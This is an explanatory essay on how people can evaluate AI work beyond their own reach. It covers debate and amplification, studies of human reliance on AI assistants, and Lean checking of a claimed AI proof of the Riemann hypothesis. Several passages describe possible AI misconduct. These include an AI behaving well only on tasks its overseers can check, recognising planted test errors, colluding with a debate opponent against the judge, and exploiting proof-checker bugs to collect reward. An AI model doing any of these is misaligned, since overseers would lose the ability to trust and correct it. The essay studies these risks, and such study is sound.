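Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") also reduces a hard question to easier ones. A person, Hugh, has an hour to answer a question. He can send smaller questions to copies of himself, who each have an hour and can consult further copies. If there are three layers of copies below the original and every Hugh above the last layer sends out ten questions, the answer draws on 1,111 hours of work, although no Hugh works more than an hour. HCH is what Hugh would answer if the layers could continue indefinitely.

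For example, if Hugh has to judge an AI's plan for a drug trial, he might ask one copy whether the trial has enough patients and another whether the dose is safe. The copy asked about the dose might ask others how the body breaks down the drug and which illnesses slow that process. The research organisation Ought called this approach "factored cognition", which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines as splitting a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time.

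Since nobody can copy Hugh, Christiano proposed using AI to approximate the copies, a method called iterated amplification. Developers first train an AI to answer simple questions as Hugh would. Hugh then answers harder questions with the help of several copies of this AI, and the developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team. They repeat these steps, hoping that each AI will be more capable than the last but still answer as Hugh would have with more time.

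Errors can build up in such a system. If a conclusion depends on 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them will be right only about 37% of the time. Asking several copies the same question removes careless slips, but all the copies share Hugh's misconceptions. Some work may also be hard to split up among copies that have only an hour each. A mathematician, for example, may need months with a problem before its parts make sense. Debate takes much less work because it examines only one branch of Hugh's tree of questions, but it relies on an opponent to find the branch with the mistake.

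### Flaws that nobody can find

That opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, says that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Both debaters can use a standard test to find out quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't give them the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each one, that the range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he challenges a range with no factor, he loses. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range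 into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. In this case the judge could run the standard test too, but most arguments have no such test.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice, now called the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice picks one part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they then debate that part in the same way. At the end, a human judges a piece small enough to check. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In earlier rounds, the gains and losses depend on whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous ones.

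Suppose one of the ten parts of Alice's argument is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one is false and that the whole argument therefore fails. If Alice picks a part at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob no longer loses just because he can't find the flaw.

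The researchers prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, a Bob with comparable computing power has one that prevents her from gaining, on average, from false claims. The computation Bob needs rises steeply with the number of parts, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. Alice can win with a true claim if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable, meaning that slightly changing the probabilities of the parts doesn't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies won't change the majority. A long argument that fails if any step is wrong is much less stable.

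The method rejects true claims if Alice can support them only with unstable arguments. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it could exclude a lot of valuable work, since many mathematical proofs are long chains. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The theorem still assumes that the human judges the small pieces at the end correctly.

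### Testing the help on people

Researchers can't easily test whether AI help improves people's judgment on problems that nobody can solve, so they use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose questions on which an AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to answer with the AI's help, and the researchers score them against the experts' answers. If people with help come close to the experts, the same kind of help might work on questions beyond any expert. Leike notes that the design only works on tasks that have experts one can trust.

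The first large test seemed encouraging. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model about exam questions and about long passages that they had little time to read. People using the model did better than either they or the model did alone.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered questions themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone judging the model's arguments, but it will stop helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

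In the best-known success of AI debate, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. People answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. The debaters could use quotations that software had confirmed were in the story, so judges could rely on some of the evidence. They often can't do that when an AI makes claims about the world.

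Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always. In one, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to an AI that was right 75% of the time. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75% without catching any of its errors. Before the conversation, half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

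The other study gave people more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each to check an AI's answer online. They answered about 74% of the questions correctly, and the AI answered 75% correctly. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI, but the list did not help. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Newer models make it easier to get good advice, but also harder to catch errors.

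The newest large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to debate. It tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

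This shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is only a little better than a coin toss. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, so an overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the other cases elsewhere.

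The debaters in this study had not been trained to persuade human judges, and such training could change the results in either direction. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training made an AI less likely to exploit errors in its reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. They also found that replacing human judges with weaker AIs is risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but lowered the small model Gemma 3 4B's from 72% to 48%.

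### AI help in peer review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help on people doing their real work, the peer reviewers at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive feedback from an AI system. Most of the feedback was about making vague criticisms more specific, and reviewers were free to ignore it. Of those who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The researchers then took 100 revised reviews in which the reviewer had followed most of the advice. Two AI researchers compared them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

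The feedback had no significant effect on how many papers the conference accepted. The experiment showed that AI can help reviewers explain their judgments better, but it couldn't show whether reviewers chose the right papers more often, because it had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool looks for errors in the papers themselves. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes a trial at STOC 2026, a leading theoretical computer science conference. Authors could run the tool on their papers before submitting them, and they opted in for over 80% of papers. One author said the tool had found a simple bug they had missed for months, which made a proof entirely wrong.

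*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey answered by 124 STOC authors, 11.6% of whom said the tool had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, the figure was 35.4%. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Even so, reviewers rarely check every step of a STOC proof, so many of these errors would probably have reached publication. NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered the tool to their authors.

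The researchers also tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors. It found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16. Every paper contained an error, so the test can't show how often the tool objects to correct work. The survey suggests it often does, since only 55.8% of the STOC authors said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

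These authors could cope with false alarms because they knew their own proofs and could quickly dismiss a bad objection. The volunteers who maintain curl could not dismiss false bug reports so easily. A critic that is often wrong can therefore be useless to an overseer who has thousands of pieces of work to check, even if it helps an expert check one.

### When people follow the assistant

AI help can make people's judgments worse. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists were right about 80% of the time normally but only 20% to 45% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The radiologists could do the task without help, but the wrong suggestions stopped many of them from using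 what they knew.

A better assistant can make people's judgment worse. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters with a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People who have learned that an assistant is nearly always right have little reason to spend time checking it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

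Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) the researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

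This evidence is a strong argument against having a person approve every decision if the only goal is accuracy. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because an overseer may be willing to reject some good work to catch a rare but dangerous output, and average performance reveals little about whether they can catch it. Researchers need to measure what people do when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did this and found that assistance made little difference on the questions the AI got wrong.

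The form of AI help affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation or confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at deciding when to trust it. The researchers also tried using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating when it was not, which gave better results than relying on either alone.

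Another option is to collect people's judgments before they see the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and AI models, covering over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AIs, because doctors and AIs made different mistakes. A panel of independent experts benefits in the same way, but the benefit disappears if the doctors copy the AI.

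### Does someone have to trust the assistant?

Suppose Hugh approves a plan because his AI assistant tells him it is safe. If he can't check the assistant's reasons, the assistant, not Hugh, has made the decision. He could ask another AI to check the assistant, but then he needs a reason to trust that AI. The main objection to counting AI-assisted judgment as human judgment is that either the judgment isn't really human or the person still needs a reason to trust another AI.

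The objection applies fully when the assistant says that it looked for problems and found none, because Hugh then depends on how hard it looked and whether it is honest. It doesn't apply when the assistant gives Hugh something he can check himself, such as an input that crashes a program or a page that contradicts a quotation.

Leike proposes building up trust in AI assistants in stages, with every chain of assistants starting from work that people judged themselves. At level one, people can judge the work alone. They train an assistant on these tasks, and at level two they use its help to judge harder work, such as a program whose bugs they can confirm once the assistant finds them. If confirming a bug takes a complicated test that could itself contain bugs, they need another assistant to check the test, which is level three.

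Leike admits it is hard to know which level a task is on. An AI may be better at judging this than its overseers, and could learn to behave well on the tasks they can check and do as it likes on the rest. He thinks level two would already be a lot of progress. It would cover any work whose flaws people could confirm if someone pointed them out.

Experiments suggest that a chain of AI overseers becomes less reliable with each extra stage. Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker AIs oversee stronger ones in four games and studied what would happen if each overseer helped to supervise the next, stronger AI. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the overseen AI became stronger. If each stage of a chain works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five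 works 59% of the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's proposal, amplified oversight. It aims to let people judge an AI's output as well as they would if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to think. AIs would help uncover those reasons, for example through debate. If an AI recommends a plan for a bad reason, an equally capable opponent may be able to recognise the reason and would have an incentive to point it out. The human could then rely on the competition between the AIs without having to trust either one.

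This answer works if at least one AI detects the problem, can explain it to a person and is trying to win. It fails if both AIs share a mistake, if they cooperate against the judge, or if neither can find the flaw. The aim also describes a hypothetical evaluator, as Christiano's original proposal did, so researchers still have to test whether real people with AI help come close to it.

A doctor who reads a blood test relies on a machine whose workings she may not understand, and we still call the diagnosis hers. Her trust is reasonable because the machine has been tested on samples with known results, and because she can order another test if a result doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. An overseer can test an AI assistant in a similar way, by occasionally planting errors and seeing whether the assistant and the person using it catch them. If the person accepts nearly every planted error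 that the assistant misses, the person adds almost nothing, and it is more honest to call the judgment the AI's. The comparison with the machine doesn't hold if the AI can recognise planted errors and behave differently the rest of the time.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method such as debate in production, and no known research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. A method that lets one person judge one difficult answer may take too long to use on thousands of answers a day.

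## If a machine has checked the work, have humans evaluated it?

Someone who judges an AI debate still has to decide which argument is right. In mathematics, software can make that decision. A proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and the result doesn't depend on whether anybody finds the proof convincing or can read it. The most famous case is from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

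### A proof that its author could not explain

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-known "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. Equivalently, it states that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of n.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the estimate treats each number x as if it had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. Up to one billion, it gives about 50,849,000 primes, and the true count is 50,847,534. The gap of about 1,700 is well below the square root of a billion, about 31,600. Mathematicians had seen this pattern as far as they could count, but counting could not show that it continues forever.

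According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge released 175,187 files instead of a paper. They contained about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no comments. He chose not to publish a prose version he had drafted with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The proof therefore fails the individual standard, even when its own author is the judge. It does little better by the expert standard. One person reading ten pages of the draft a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish. A thousand experts could divide it up and finish in five weeks, but each would have to trust the other 999 about their parts. They would also miss errors, like the medical reviewers who found less than a third of the errors planted in ordinary papers.

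Yet a day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

### What Lean's kernel does

A proof in Lean is a very long expression built out of axioms, definitions and theorems that Lean has already accepted. Lean's kernel, the small core of the program that users have to trust, determines what each piece of the expression proves. It accepts the whole only if the pieces fit together by fixed rules and the result is exactly the statement to be proved.

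For example, suppose a proof concludes that 7 is odd by using the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The kernel checks that the proof also shows that 7 is prime and that 7 is greater than 2. If either part is missing, the kernel rejects the step, even if it looks obvious to a person.

Because the kernel examines only the finished expression, it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof. The author can be careless, dishonest or an AI. The proof serves as a certificate, like those that make problems in the class NP easy to check. A formal proof can also establish a negative claim. The Riemann hypothesis says that no zero lies off the line, and a formal proof would establish this without anyone searching for such a zero. But the certificate can be enormous, and a true statement may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

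### Four checks in one day

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave four criteria in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) for judging AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied them to Alpöge's proof.

| Criterion | How the communities settled it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory read it | Proving a different theorem |
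| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it | Missing or broken parts |
| The code proves that statement | Two programs compared the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement | Code that quietly redefines a term |
| The proof is valid | Several separately written checkers accepted it | A bug in one checker |

Compiling the code can be hard at this scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

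The people checking the Riemann proof avoided that danger by exporting the proof to a file that contains no code to run. Sutherland (2026) published this file in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* so that others could repeat the check. One checking program took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, so an AI from the company behind the proof also helped test it. This would be a serious weakness if people had to rely on Claude's report of the results. But dozens of people produced the same export file from the code, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers on it.

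### The line that people had to read

Software performed most of this work, but people still had to judge whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version reads

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

In words, if s is a zero of the zeta function and not one of the listed exceptions, its real part is one half. The exceptions include the trivial zeros, which are −2, −4, −6 and so on. A reader needs to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, because otherwise the formula would leave −2 off the list. The number 1 is also listed because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

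The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described how they built the theory around it and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered this work. They also wrote the formal statement of the hypothesis before Alpöge had a proof, so neither he nor Claude could adjust it to fit their proof.

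A small mistake can make a statement false. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right at first glance. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false because the code doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

This mistake would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because an AI could prove the easier version and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

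Other statements take far longer to read than the Riemann hypothesis. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that no mistake in the definitions made the statement false, but a mistake could still have made it easier to prove.

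### Who checks the checker?

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem. Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems. Training could motivate an AI to do so, since a system rewarded for every proof the kernel accepts gets the same reward for a successful trick as for a real proof.

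This worry became pressing in 2026, when AI systems got very good at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. He had not seen an AI exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to.

Lean's developers responded partly by making it easier to run several checkers on the same proof, so a false proof has to get past all of them. Like adding members to a jury, this helps against independent mistakes but not shared ones. Different programmers wrote the checkers, so the checkers are unlikely to share a programming mistake, but they all follow Lean's logic and could all be wrong if that logic were flawed.

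The developers therefore also wanted a checker with a proof of its own reliability. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes one named con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote it under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's method can't accept a proof that 0 = 1. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to guard against bugs in the software that runs it.

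This is somewhat circular, because Claude found the Riemann proof and also wrote a checker that accepts it. The official Lean kernel checked Claude's proof that the checker is reliable, but the kernel had bugs of its own. Still, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past Lean's kernel, con-leche and several checkers that other people had written. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the same 17 million lines exploited a different bug in each.

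Proof checkers have a good but short record on AI proofs. Aaronson wrote in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people had retracted several without one. Even if people had thoroughly checked 250 certified results and found no errors, that would only rule out an error rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, and few of the actual results have had such a check. The better reason for confidence is that people know what the checkers do and can run them again.

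### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers were already arguing about proofs like this in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Their proof split the problem into more than a thousand cases, far too many to check by hand, so they used a computer.

Secco and Pereira (2017) report in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley, the audience split by age. People over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

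The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians expected a proof to be convincing, expressible in a formal language, and surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. The new proof was not surveyable. People trusted it because they trusted the computer, based on evidence about how such machines behave. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew this theorem by a kind of experiment, with an experiment's risk of error.

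Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He argued that if a good mathematician writes a proof too hard for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's proof that nobody can follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that trusting a calculation depends partly on experience, but said this was nothing new, since a person doing a long sum on paper also relies on memory and attention that sometimes fail.

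The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such theorems partly from experience. He added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a mathematician's. This seems right for the Riemann proof. If a person read all 250,000 pages and found no mistake, that would be much weaker evidence that the proof is correct than con-leche's check.

By Teller's distinction, the Riemann proof is a proof in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't settle whether humans have evaluated it. The distinction O. Bradley Bassler suggested in 2006 between local and global surveyability helps answer that question. A proof is locally surveyable if somebody can check each step, and globally surveyable if somebody can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. Software checks the steps of the Riemann proof better than people could, but nobody yet grasps why together they prove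 the theorem.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal balls cannot be packed more tightly than in the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the journal gave it to twelve referees, who worked for years until they quit from exhaustion. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after Hales submitted it, and doubts remained.

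Hales, frustrated with the delay, started a project to have proof assistants check the whole proof. An international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 years of combined work and about half a million lines of code.

The machine check settled a question that twelve experts could not, and it also improved the proof that people read. Hales rebuilt the argument around Christian Marchal's better way of dividing up space and wrote a book explaining the new version. He found that, until shortly before the end of the project, improving the mathematics helped more than translating it into code.

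Hales understood his proof long before software confirmed it, whereas Alpöge had the confirmation first. Both proofs meet the assisted standard for judging whether a theorem is true, but only Hales could have explained to a referee why his theorem is true.

### Correct but not yet understood

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, adopted in 2018, requires that a solution appear in a refereed publication, that two years pass after it is published, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute can judge acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards that the solution attracts. It then convenes a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and can still decide against a prize.

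This is a very demanding form of the institutional standard, and Alpöge's files don't meet it. Even if a refereed paper came out in January 2027, the institute could not consider it before 2029.

The institute explains its reasons further in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), a statement of 4 December. It calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It admits that it wrote the rules when formal checking was far less developed, but thinks that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold.

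Mathematicians used to have to understand a long proof before accepting it, because they had no other way to find out whether it was right. Now they can accept one without understanding it. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the result within a day, and other mathematicians may do so before anybody can explain it. The 2018 rules don't mention understanding, so the institute may have to decide whether acceptance without it is enough. Its December statement suggests that acceptance alone isn't enough.

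In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues apply this to formal proofs. They expect Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and nobody is likely to build on the code.

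The Riemann hypothesis is different, because people did not know whether it was true. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume it. Those that need only the version Alpöge proved became theorems when the checks finished, whether or not their authors understood his code. People who only want to use a result mostly need it to be correct, while understanding matters more to those who want to extend the method or learn where else it might work.

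People are also starting to understand the proof better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version passed the same kinds of check the next day.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) already makes the outline of the argument clear. If a zero lay off the line, a symmetry in the zeta function would guarantee a zero to the right of the line. That zero would force certain weighted sums over prime numbers above a ceiling in some distant range. The proof shows that the sums stay below the ceiling throughout such ranges, so the zero can't exist.

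Mathematicians can follow every part of this except the proof of the ceiling. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with several AI systems, reduces the ceiling to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that also leaves the hardest estimate unproved.

A proof with the same kind of certificate can be much easier to understand. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on certain problems. A mathematician at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof with an Anthropic model and shared it with four computer scientists. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof in under 30 pages, in four main steps, and connects each to earlier work.

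When Scott Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he did not yet understand the proof of the conjecture, which he had posed with Andris Ambainis. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had gone through and understood it. He had only a Lean certificate for the Riemann proof.

A proof that experts can read may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within hours of its posting, people using AI models reported problems in it.

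### More proofs than readers

The Riemann proof was checked in a day because it got so much attention, but most AI proofs get far less. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. If each needed two referees for a month, checking them all would take about 120 person-years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that almost no human had understood any of the proofs when they came out. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on one of the problems, complained that the text mentioned earlier results by name without discussing them properly.

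OpenAI supplied Lean code for fewer than half of the papers. Buzzard reports that three papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error that Lean's kernel would have caught.

The code can also give false reassurance. According to Buzzard, some 290 results come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

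Even when the code proves the main theorem, it may not support the written proof. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions. They show that the solution's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A written proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true, so someone who learns the argument from it may learn a mistake.

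Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining results would fail his four tests, but for many of them nobody had run all four. Computers can compile and compare in bulk, but reading 290 statements takes people who know both Lean and the relevant field, and few people do. Machine checking therefore greatly reduces the work of experts, but the part that remains still grows with the number of results.

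### Work that has no formal statement

The Riemann proof shows that people can safely accept work far beyond what any of them could evaluate directly. They need a short statement of what the work must achieve and a checker that can confirm it does. In this case, people had agreed on the statement long before the AI started, and they could read it in a minute.

Software comes closest to this outside mathematics, because programmers can also prove that a program meets a formal description. But the description is easy to get wrong. If a company asks for a program to sort its customers by name, and requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The company also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input, and real programs need thousands of such requirements.

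In most other fields, a checker can confirm only part of the work. In the heart-drug trial, a proof assistant could confirm that the figure of about 3,200 patients per group follows from the assumed death rates. Somebody would still have to judge whether those rates are realistic and whether deaths within a year are the right thing to measure, because these are claims about patients that need evidence from outside the proof.

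Some of the precautions still apply. An overseer can write down what would count as success before the AI begins, as Loeffler and Stoll did without knowing who would use their statement. She can also ask the AI to separate the parts that software can check from the parts that need judgment, then have several tools from different makers check the first kind and reserve her experts for the second. How much this helps depends on how much of the work a short statement can capture. A political speech or a plan to reform a school has no separate statement, so people have to read and judge the whole thing.

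## Can humans evaluate research on AI alignment itself?

Nobody has formally defined what it means for an AI system to be safe, so no proof assistant can confirm that a new system is safe. People have to judge its safety from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. There may be too much of this research for people to finish in time, and many plans rely on AI systems to do much of it. People must then judge the AI systems' research. If they approve a flawed result, they may release a dangerous AI system and then rely on it to study the next one.

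### Why hand the research to AI

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) describes two feedback loops: AI systems can speed up both the development of more capable AI and safety research. If development runs at machine speed while safety research is limited by the pace of a small number of human experts, the experts will probably run out of time.

He therefore suggests aiming for what Jan Leike calls an alignment MVP, or minimum viable product. This is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and the MVP could then help with that harder job. Aiming for an MVP also makes evaluation easier, because people only need to recognise research as good as the best experts produce.

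### Judging the research or the researcher

People can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. A physicist can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while most other people have to rely on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

Most judgments depend on both the output itself and what we know about its source. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

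A manager might catch the bugs that an honest programmer leaves by accident but miss bugs that a dishonest one hides. Her review is good enough if she has reason to think the programmer is honest. Researchers often have evidence of each other's honesty, but such evidence is harder to get about an AI. A review that is adequate for research by humans may therefore be inadequate for research by an AI.

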